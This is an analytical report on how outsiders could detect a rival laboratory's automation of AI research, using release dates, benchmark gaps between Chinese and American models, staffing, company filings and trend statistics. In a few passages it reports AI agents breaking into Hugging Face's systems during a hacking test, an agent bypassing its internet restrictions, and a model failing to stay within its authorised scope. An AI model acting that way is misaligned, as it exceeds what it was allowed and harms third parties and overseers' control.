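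A shortage of chips can delay releases, because companies need chips both to train models and to run them for customers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an allegation that Z.ai postponed releases for lack of chips. Chinese laboratories have much less hardware than American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 times. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If new chips arrived, several delayed models might come out at once and look like a burst of research.

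Government reviews can delay releases from some companies and not others. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models (those the public cannot download) for cyber risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework does not seem to cover open models so far. If reviews delay American releases while Chinese companies publish open models without them, China will appear to be speeding up.

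OpenAI delayed its work for safety reasons several times in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking skills, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and their use of tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in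 October as planned, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These events barely affected the release dates. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 17 November Epoch AI had tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap was at most 75 days, shorter than the 98 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If OpenAI had not disclosed the events, the release dates would have given an analyst no reason to suspect a pause or a shelved model. A longer delay might also have been misleading, because it would have looked like slow research when the cause was unauthorised actions by AI agents.

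### Models that outsiders have not seen

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it publicly. OpenAI published results for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. METR found similar delays at Anthropic.

Some models also have a period of restricted access, as Claude Mythos Preview did after Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI has no score for it, so it does not appear among the 17 leaders.

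By a rough calculation, someone who judged Anthropic only by the models on sale would have been about two months behind. On Anthropic's private version of the index, Mythos Preview was 4.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. If the two scales are comparable, Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index, where the best public model on the day of its announcement had 157.9. OpenAI reached about 161 with GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later. Anthropic's first generally available model to do so was Claude Fable 5, released 63 days after the Mythos announcement.

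Automation could lengthen the delay before a model's release. Chips serving customers cannot run automated researchers at the same time, so the better a model is at research, the more research a company gives up by selling access to it. A laboratory that had automated much of its work might therefore release models less often while its research was speeding up. It could do this for purely commercial reasons, without intending to deceive anyone.

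### How far behind are Chinese models?

A government can measure how many months a rival's best public models trail the leading ones, and watch whether the gap changes, instead of counting releases. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, and the questions for two of the benchmarks were not public (CAISI (2026)). V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The two models' ECI scores are also close, at 149.7 and 150.0. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked equal to models only two months old.

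Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the gap between open and closed models is a useful though imperfect guide to how far China lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. This estimate used a lenient test, which counted an open model as caught up if it outscored the closed one in at least 5% of many reruns of the scoring on random samples of the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or six to seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 to 16 points a year.

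The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on cyber tests in October.

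| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models on cyber tasks, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
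| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models across dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months |

Some of the lower figures may be low because developers tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight, close to CAISI's result. But private tests may overstate the gap, according to the post, because people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

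Public impressions of a model release can differ widely from measurements, as they did when Kimi K3 launched in July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their test of its hacking skills. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never took full control of a target, while the best models did so in about 20. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek in 2025, and keep describing China as catching up although evaluations consistently place it behind.

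### What a changing gap would mean

Suppose a country is seven months behind and automation makes its progress 1.3 times as fast, while the leader's pace stays the same. The gap would shrink by 0.3 months every month, to about 3.4 months after a year. Published estimates of today's gap already differ by that much, so an analyst would have to repeat the same test over time to see the change.

Results from repeated tests conflict on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that open models' lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI found that their lag on general capability had grown slightly, from three months to four. The Business Times reported that Bloomberg Intelligence saw the best Chinese model's shortfall on the LiveBench benchmark drop from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October. A percentage gap like that doesn't convert into months,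 and it tends to shrink as both sides approach the maximum score.

Even a reliable trend in the gap between American and Chinese models would measure only relative speed. If research at American laboratories sped up and Chinese ones kept pace by copying them, both would move faster but the gap would stay the same. And if the Americans paused their training, as OpenAI did, the gap could close without any change in China.

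Because some models are unreleased, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. If Mythos Preview would have scored about 161, counting it in April 2026 would have added about 3 points to the American lead, or more than two months of progress. The gap would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better model than it had released. Most Chinese developers publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, but Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only as a paid service, and it scored slightly higher on the ECI than GLM-5.2. AISI also warned that the narrower gap it found in cyber did not predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. To find out whether a rival has automated its research, a government would need to know about the model that the rival's own researchers are using, and none of these comparisons include it.

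## What do research output and hiring reveal?

A government can try to count a rival's researchers and what they produce, even though it may never learn which model they are using. Automation should raise output per researcher, measured in papers, patents, lines of code or points on a capability index. It should also raise the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute.

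Suppose a laboratory with 500 researchers gains 15 points on a capability index in one year, then gains another 15 the next year with 400 researchers. Its output per 100 researchers has risen 25%, from 3 points to 3.75. But if the missing 100 people moved to a product team and still spend half their time on models, the laboratory has the equivalent of 450 researchers and the rise is only 11%. An outsider would need to know how those people divide their time to tell which figure is right.

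### Why code multiplies faster than results

Anthropic's engineers now add eight times as much code a day to the company's shared codebase as they did in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The company's research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, and METR estimated a speed-up of only 1.9-fold in the company's models. These comparisons have different starting points, but the gain is smaller when the measure is closer to improvement in the models.

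Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but that estimate is a poor measure of their value, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

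Other steps also fall behind. A team that used to spend one hour checking each day's code would need eight hours to check eight times as much. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. It has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Studies of other companies have found similar gaps. He and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI multiplied pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) by 2.09 at one firm. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

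Amdahl's law could explain a gap of that size. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times as fast, a team can put out 1.3 times as many releases. Programmers may instead have used AI to start projects that they never finished.

Outsiders cannot see a rival's private code, so they would have to count what it publishes. That count is rising almost everywhere. Anthropic notes that GitHub, a website that stores much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. At that rate the annual total would be about 14 times as high. A Chinese laboratory whose public commits had risen tenfold would therefore have grown more slowly than the site as a whole. Comparing laboratories with one another might reveal only differences in their use of coding tools, which was already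 routine at the leading companies.

### Why papers become scarcer

Papers are public, but leading laboratories publish few of them. DeepSeek published seven foundational papers between January 2024 and April 2026, so one more or one fewer would have changed its output by 14%. An analyst could also count a company's minor publications, but these may have little to do with its best models.

AI can also make paper counts misleading. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many included computer-checked proofs, but the company warned that the others could contain errors. OpenAI's papers per employee would show an enormous jump that month. The jump would be evidence that OpenAI had a model capable of a great deal of mathematical work, but not that the model had improved the company's own AI research.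 OpenAI also chose when to publish, so the date is weak evidence of when the work became possible.

The more a discovery helps a laboratory compete, the more reason the laboratory has to hide it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining. Anthropic kept details of what was driving its speed-up out of METR's published report. A laboratory's papers per researcher might therefore fall just as its researchers became more productive. A lack of publications can itself be evidence of secret work, and in 1942 a Soviet physicist inferred an American bomb project from missing papers on nuclear fission. But a company that fears its competitors will also stop publishing.

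Patents have similar weaknesses. Applications usually become public 18 months after filing, and a company may prefer to keep a training method secret, since competitors cannot easily work it out from the finished product.

The remaining measure of output is improvement in the models themselves. Outsiders can test a released model without relying on what the laboratory chooses to publish about its research, so gains on a capability index are a better measure of output than papers or code. These gains are still subject to the errors of any such index, and dividing them by staff adds errors in the staff count.

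### Staff numbers may rise before they fall

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and his colleagues proposed 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. Most, such as surveys of researchers, records of AI systems sabotaging experiments, and lists of actions that AI may take without approval, depend on cooperation from AI companies. One would use software to track how researchers spend their time. Chan and his colleagues say that a shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its work would be strong evidence of automation.

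They recommend that third parties, such as non-profit research organisations, start with two measures that they can estimate from public sources: the number of researchers and the way companies divide their compute. They also propose the capital share:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ total research spending × 100

The headcount should include only people who do AI research, broken down by team and seniority, and exclude business, marketing and legal staff and those who build products on existing models. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could reduce this headcount, because a few researchers with AI could do the work of many. But staff numbers also change with funding cycles, the job market and company strategy.

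A more serious difficulty is that automation may increase hiring until nearly all the research is automated. One reason is that, in Greenblatt's equation, a fourfold gain in productivity that makes algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast also multiplies the gain from adding one more researcher by 2.15. If salaries stayed the same, the laboratory would have more reason to recruit as long as people still did something that AI could not, such as choosing which problems to study. Once AI can do that too, another employee may add no more than another copy of the model, and the laboratory could stop hiring.

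Chan and colleagues warn that their measures may barely register the last step of automation. AI could already be doing nearly all of the work while people still limited the pace by setting the research direction. Handing that final task to AI could greatly accelerate progress, although AI's share of the work would hardly change. A government that waited for a rival's research staff to shrink might therefore see steady hiring the whole time automation was spreading, including at a laboratory where AI led a quarter of the work, as Claude did at Anthropic in August 2026.

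The capital share should rise more steadily, since AI workers use compute and don't draw salaries. But it would also rise if a company trained a larger model, paid more for chips or wasted them. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. If compute for running AI inside the company grows faster than compute for serving customers, business growth is a less likely explanation. They rate this breakdown as highly sensitive, so a foreign government is unlikely to get it from the company.

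### Job advertisements and online profiles

A laboratory that had automated routine programming might advertise for people to supervise AI agents or judge their results. The wording of advertisements could be more informative than their number, because the number changes sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. A company with 1,000 employees that loses 15% of them each year must hire 350 people to grow by 20% in a year, but only 150 to stay the same size. If it stops growing, its hiring falls by 57% even though nobody has lost a job to AI. A company can also leave an advertisement open after filling the post, or use one advertisement to recruit ten people.

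Chan and colleagues mention LinkedIn as a public source for headcount and hiring trends. Unlike job advertisements, its profiles show who joined, who left and where they went. But people write their own profiles and may update them late. Some American laboratories also give most technical employees the title "member of technical staff", which makes it hard to tell researchers from product engineers. LinkedIn is less useful for China, where it closed its local service in 2023, so analysts would need to use Chinese recruitment sites or the names on research papers.

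### Counting the people on DeepSeek's papers

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston tried this with DeepSeek in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. They searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, and found enough data on 211 to trace their publications and past employers.

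DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press accounts had suggested. Half had at least 249 citations, and the median h-index (the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each) was 7. The median was 6 for the 265 people credited in OpenAI's document on its o1 model. This supports the explanation that skilled people, not AI, were behind DeepSeek's unexpectedly efficient models.

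The study also shows that researchers are hard to count from a list of names, because DeepSeek changed its labels from paper to paper. Its first paper had 86 authors and credited another 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design as non-authors, 40 of whom became authors on later papers. The second paper and the V3 paper divided people by department, while the R1 paper only separated core contributors from the rest.

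| DeepSeek paper | Everyone credited | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 139 | 86 authors |
| Second paper | 156 | 105 in research and engineering |
| V3 | 197 | 148 in research and engineering |
| R1 | 194 | 18 core contributors |

Between the first paper and R1, the number of people credited rose by 40%, while the narrower group shrank by 79% only because DeepSeek had started using a stricter label. An analyst who took the narrower figures at face value might think the company had replaced four fifths of its researchers within about a year. Choosing between the two R1 figures changes output per researcher by a factor of almost 11.

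Another flaw in the totals is that they include everyone who has ever appeared on one of the papers, so they can only grow. Hoover Institution (2026) published an update by the same researchers that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The pool grew from 223 to 356 authors, a rise of 60% in about a year, despite a stricter rule for inclusion. The total would have been the same even if DeepSeek had dismissed 100 of them.

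Author lists are better used to follow particular people. In the 2025 study, 31 researchers appeared on all five papers, and the update found 31 on all seven. Anyone on all seven must also have been on the first five, so the core group seems to have stayed with the company until V4 in April 2026. The two groups may not match exactly, because this group's median citations were 501 in the original study but the earlier figure is roughly 700 in the update, so either the membership or the data changed. A stable core with many new colleagues looks like ordinary growth, but it is also what Chan and colleagues would expect from a partly automated laboratory that was still short of people.

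Catalogues can also confuse one researcher with another. Zegart and Johnston found 15 DeepSeek authors listed with current American affiliations, including some at a children's hospital and a drug company. A few may have moved or still have an old post on record, but OpenAlex has probably mixed up others with researchers of the same name. Such errors affect estimates of a team's size less than claims about where its members trained.

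### A worked example from Z.ai's accounts

Stock exchange filings give firmer numbers. Z.ai (Zhipu) listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now reports its staff and spending every six months. MiniMax is listed there too. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private, and the accounts of large listed companies such as Google and Meta cover many businesses besides AI research.

Z.ai had 981 permanent employees on 30 June 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That was 98 more than a year earlier. But it had 1,094 six months earlier, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its former registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. An analyst could therefore report that Z.ai's workforce had grown by 11% or shrunk by 10%, depending on the starting date.

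Z.ai was changing its business at the same time. It used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, which takes delivery staff. In the first half of 2026 this brought in 13.5% of revenue, down from 73.7% in 2025, because sales of models over the internet grew quickly. Revenue from installations also fell by a fifth compared with the first half of 2025, and spending on sales and marketing fell by 15%. Some of the 113 posts that disappeared after December may well have been in delivery, sales or marketing.

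The table shows how much the classification of staff could affect estimates of output per researcher. It assumes that Z.ai's models improved at a constant pace, so every change in output per researcher comes from the staff count. In all but the first two rows, it also assumes that three quarters of the December staff were researchers, the same proportion as on DeepSeek's V3 paper.

| Assumption | Staff counted before | Staff counted after | Output per researcher |
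|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts, June 2025 to June 2026 | 883 | 981 | Down 10% |
| Everyone counts, December 2025 to June 2026 | 1,094 | 981 | Up 12% |
| All the lost posts were outside research | 820 | 820 | No change |
| All the lost posts were in research | 820 | 707 | Up 16% |
| As above, and Z.ai moves 100 researchers to a product team | 820 | 607 | Up 35% |

The true figure could lie outside this range. If Z.ai had cut 200 non-research jobs and hired 87 researchers, output per researcher would have fallen by about 10% since December. The count also leaves out contractors and other non-permanent staff.

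Measuring the models' improvement adds more uncertainty. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Z.ai gained 2.8 points in the 83 days between GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, or about 12 points a year. It gained 8.9 points in the next 176 days, up to GLM-5.2, or more than 18 a year. If its research staff stayed the same size, output per researcher would seem to have risen by half. But if GLM-4.7's score were 1.5 points too low, the rates would be about 19 and 15 points a year, and output per researcher would seem to have fallen. An error of that size is quite possible, because the index's uncertainty range for a single model can span ten points.

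### Z.ai's spending on people and machines

Z.ai's pay and research costs allow a rough estimate of the capital share. The total pay of all employees is the most Z.ai could have spent on researchers. Subtracting it from research spending gives the least it could have spent on everything else, mainly compute but also costs such as data.

| Z.ai, millions of yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
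|---|---|---|
| Research and development spending | 1,594.7 | 2,131.2 |
| Pay of all employees, including share awards | 499.6 | 482.1 |
| Share awards | 158.9 | 85.8 |
| Minimum non-pay share of research spending | 69% | 77% |
| The same without share awards | 76% | 81% |

The non-pay share rose by almost 9 points in a year, as it would if AI were taking over people's work. Excluding share awards, which companies often give around the time they list on a stock exchange, removes about half of the rise. Z.ai's awards went from 24 million yuan in 2024 to 558 million in 2025. In a comparison of all of 2025 with the first half of 2026, the non-pay share would seem to jump from 57% to 77%.

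Classification also affects the non-pay share. If a quarter of the 2026 pay went to people outside research, the share for that half-year would be 83% instead of 77%, with no change in anyone's work. The rest of the increase fits the company's explanation that it spent more on training models.

Capital expenditure would be a worse substitute for compute. Z.ai's capital expenditure fell by 84% in 2025, while its research spending rose by 45%. The company had switched from leasing computing equipment, which it recorded as capital expenditure, to buying computing as a service. In the first half of 2026, its capital expenditure was seven times as high as a year before, largely because Z.ai had bought another company, including its property and equipment.

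### What companies tell their investors

The text of Z.ai's filings contains more direct evidence of automation than the financial accounts do. In its results for 2025, the company said it encouraged employees to let its AI agent take over most standardised tasks. In its results for the first half of 2026, it said that AI largely completed code generation, bug fixing and test writing on its own, while staff designed solutions and looked for new directions.

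Z.ai says an agent running on GLM-5.3 helped engineers adapt its model-serving software to Chinese chips, halving the time needed to develop certain components. It says other agents turn professional work into training exercises for the next model, test whether the exercises can be solved, and look for ways to cheat on them. Z.ai calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement.

By this account, coding help is routine at Z.ai and AI has begun to take on larger parts of some projects. The claims come from a company that wants investors to believe in its technology, and no outsider has published a check of them. But Z.ai also told investors that building the exercises still takes considerable human intervention and that many engineers are still involved. Those admissions make its description more believable, and an outsider could not have inferred them from a ratio of staff to output.

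## How long after the event would the signs appear?

Z.ai reports to its investors every six months, so a change in how it does research could take half a year or more to show up in its accounts. Patents take even longer. New models give outsiders evidence sooner, but that evidence is also delayed, because any help from AI that shows in a model's score came from earlier models, as Anthropic pointed out about Claude Mythos Preview.

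Automation at a rival laboratory would affect public test scores only after AI had found better methods, the laboratory had trained a model with them, tested it privately and released it, and outsiders had tested it. Analysts would then need results from more models before they could be confident that the pace had changed, because one good score is weak evidence.

### From a better method to a public score

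The time AI needs to find better methods is the hardest step to estimate. Laboratories usually need time to get the most out of a new model. When Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview, four gave it a 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher or engineer after three months of work on the software around it. Laboratories also need to test promising ideas in large experiments before relying on them. A delay of one to three months seems plausible, but it is an assumption.

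Training a model may add two to six months to the delay. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took 55 days, according to the data notes in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic built three unreleased models over about six months in 2026, finishing one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

Laboratories then use their models internally before releasing them. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It announced the model six weeks later, and a Claude model of about the same ability reached the public 15 weeks after staff got access. OpenAI published o3's results 17 weeks before releasing the model.

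Testing is usually quick. The British and American testing bodies published their results on Kimi K3's hacking skills a week after its release. A score on Epoch AI's index can take longer, because it needs results from several benchmarks.

| Step | Shortest delay | Longest delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds better methods | 1 month | 3 months | Assumption |
| The laboratory trains a model with them | 2 months | 6 months | DeepSeek V3, Anthropic's unreleased models |
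| It uses the model privately, then releases it | 1.5 months | 4 months | Mythos Preview, o3 |
| Outsiders test the model | 1 week | 1 month | Kimi K3, assumption for the longest |
| Total | About 5 months | 14 months | |

The steps can overlap, because a laboratory can add a new method to a model it is already training. They can also take much longer than the table allows, since no company has to release a model.

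Anthropic's researchers had already been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when outsiders saw its score in April. The model could have begun to affect research only after 24 February. Opus 4.7 came out 51 days later and stayed on the old trend, as expected if a model takes months to build. Mythos 5 followed in June, so Mythos Preview had at most 15 weeks to contribute to it.

### How long a change of slope takes to show

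Once faster research reaches public models, their scores rise above the old trend. The gap is small at first, so scoring errors can hide it. How long it stays hidden depends on the sizes of the speed-up and the errors.

Suppose a rival's best models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, the rate Epoch AI calculated for the world's best models since September 2024. Suppose also that each score has a standard error of 2 points, so about 95% of scores fall within 4 points of the true value. This error is realistic, since the 95% interval for Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index was about 8 points wide, and Epoch AI's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

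At the old pace, the rival gains about 1.17 points a month. If its pace doubles, it gains another 1.17 points a month on top of that, so its models climb above the old trend by the same amount every month. An analyst who treats two standard errors as the threshold can work out the wait:

months until a model stands out = 2 × standard error ÷ extra points per month

If the pace doubles, the extra gain is 1.17 points a month, so it takes about 3.4 months to add up to 4 points. If the pace rises by 30%, the extra gain is 0.35 points a month and the wait is more than 11 months.

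These are the dates on which an average model would reach the threshold. Errors lower scores as often as they raise them, so a model released on one of these dates has an even chance of crossing the threshold. For a 90% chance, the analyst would have to wait 5.6 months if the pace had doubled, and almost 19 months if it had risen by 30%.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. Epoch AI's estimate for the period after April 2024 was about 15 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. If the true pace were 18 and the analyst had assumed 14, the rival would appear to be moving 1.3 times as fast as before, although its pace had not changed.

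### Why one model above the line is not enough

A single model can cross the threshold by chance. If the pace hasn't changed, about 2.3% of models will still score more than two standard errors above the trend. An analyst who checked 20 models would have a 37% chance of finding at least one above the threshold.

A model can also be above the line because of a single jump, as Mythos Preview may have been. To rule that out, the analyst has to compare it with a later model. Both scores contain errors, so the error in their difference is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, and the later model must gain about 5.7 points more than the old pace predicts. At a doubled pace, that takes another 4.9 months.

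Extra models in between shorten the wait only slightly, from 4.9 months with two models to 4.3 with five evenly spaced ones. An analyst still needs enough time between the first and last models. A company such as Z.ai, which has been releasing a model every seven to twelve weeks, would release about two or three more models in 4.9 months.

| New pace | Extra points a month | Months until one model stands out | Further months to rule out a single jump | Total |
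|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.35 | 11.4 | 16.2 | 27.6 |
| 1.5x | 0.58 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| 2x | 1.17 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| 4x | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 10x | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Ho and colleagues got faster results when they tested their method on simulated data in which the pace of progress doubled on a known date. The method took two to three months to detect the change. But their example had 600 models over ten years, about five a month, which is far more than any one laboratory releases. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up, which matters for an analyst studying one country, because its models are a minority of the data.

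Errors in the scores mattered most. When Ho and colleagues raised this noise from half their baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. The method's quick detection also came with false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Ho and colleagues concluded that the method was useful for flagging possible accelerations, which analysts should then check against other evidence.

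### The acceleration of April 2024

Real data contain at least one clear change of pace, so we can check how long analysts took to find it. Epoch AI collected scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace. For each one, it fitted two straight lines that met on that date and measured how far the records lay from them.

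The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly 90% faster. To check how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the records. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. However, Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

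The date is very uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x. A government trying to match the change to a particular event, such as the opening of a data centre, would have had to consider events across those 17 months.

The April 2024 break seems to have first appeared in print 20 months later, in December 2025, when Ho and colleagues published their paper. They measured a speed-up of 1.95x, just below their 2x threshold, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration.

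An earlier hint came in March 2025, when METR published a study of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that time horizons might have gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every four during 2024. The study appeared 11 months after Epoch AI's date and used a different measure.

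The worked example gives a similar delay. When growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the gap from the old trend grows by about 0.6 points a month. With an error of 2 points, a single model would stand out after about 7 months, and ruling out a one-off jump would take another 9 or 10. That would have brought the analyst to August 2025. According to Ho and colleagues, someone who had extended the old trend in September 2024, five months after the break, would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

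AI research automation probably did not cause the acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of four measures showed an acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, and two separate straight lines generally predicted best. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, while other models have gained 6.

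Even this explanation doesn't fit the date neatly, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after Epoch AI's interval had ended. A government that saw the acceleration in a rival's models might have attributed it to automation, and could not have ruled that out from the scores.

### When the measurements change

Analysts sometimes revise the scores themselves. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption behind its time horizons, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut is worth about 1.3 months of progress, which can matter over a short period. At that rate, horizons double 1.5 times in six months. If the full correction applied to the newest model but not to one six months older, the measured gain would be only about 1.2 doublings. The measured pace would fall by about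 a fifth, which could hide a 1.3x speed-up.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its estimate in the other direction. It had calculated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and later shortened this to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Two newer models then exceeded both trends.

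AISI's experience shows how hard it is to know which trend to compare a new model with. An analyst using the 8-month trend would have raised an alarm about models that were normal on the 4.7-month trend. As with Mythos Preview, the two newest models could have been a one-off jump or the start of a third, faster trend.

### Thirteen months at Anthropic

Access to a laboratory does not guarantee an early answer. METR did not have to wait for models to be released, but it only reported in November 2026 a rise in Anthropic's pace that it dated to October 2025. Part of the delay was because METR started late. It began its assessment on 12 August 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

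Estimates of the speed-up in AI R&D rose as new models arrived. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7x. METR's estimate of 1.9x was higher because it included the newest unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration at the time.

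According to thezvi, the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

Dating AI's contribution is even harder. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the faster pace of late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. So although progress sped up in October 2025, AI may not have become the main reason until after that. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

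### Which warnings would come too late?

The total delay in the table is the time before the first model is tested plus the time needed to see a change of slope. The earliest warning assumes the shortest steps and an analyst who accepts one model above the line as evidence. The latest assumes the longest steps and an analyst who waits to rule out a single jump. The last column gives the extra progress the rival has made by then, in months of work at its old pace.

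| New pace | Earliest warning | Latest warning | Extra progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 16 months | 42 months | 5 to 12 months |
| 2x | 8 months | 22 months | 8 to 22 months |
| 4x | 6 months | 17 months | 18 to 50 months |
| 10x | 5 months | 15 months | 4 to 11 years |

Better tests would shorten the wait for small speed-ups more than for large ones. If the scoring error fell from 2 points to 1, the earliest warning would come almost six months sooner for a 1.3x pace but only about six days sooner for a 10x pace, because nearly all of the delay at 10x comes from training and releasing models.

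A warning of a 1.3x pace would come late but probably still be useful, because a rival seven months behind the leader would need almost two years to catch up at that pace, if the leader did not speed up too. At double the pace, the rival would catch up in seven months, before even the earliest warning.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses a tenfold pace for full automation. At that pace, the rival would have made about four years of extra progress by the earliest warning. Automated researchers might also shorten some of the steps, so the warning could come sooner than the table suggests, unless the laboratory kept its chips for research and delayed its releases.

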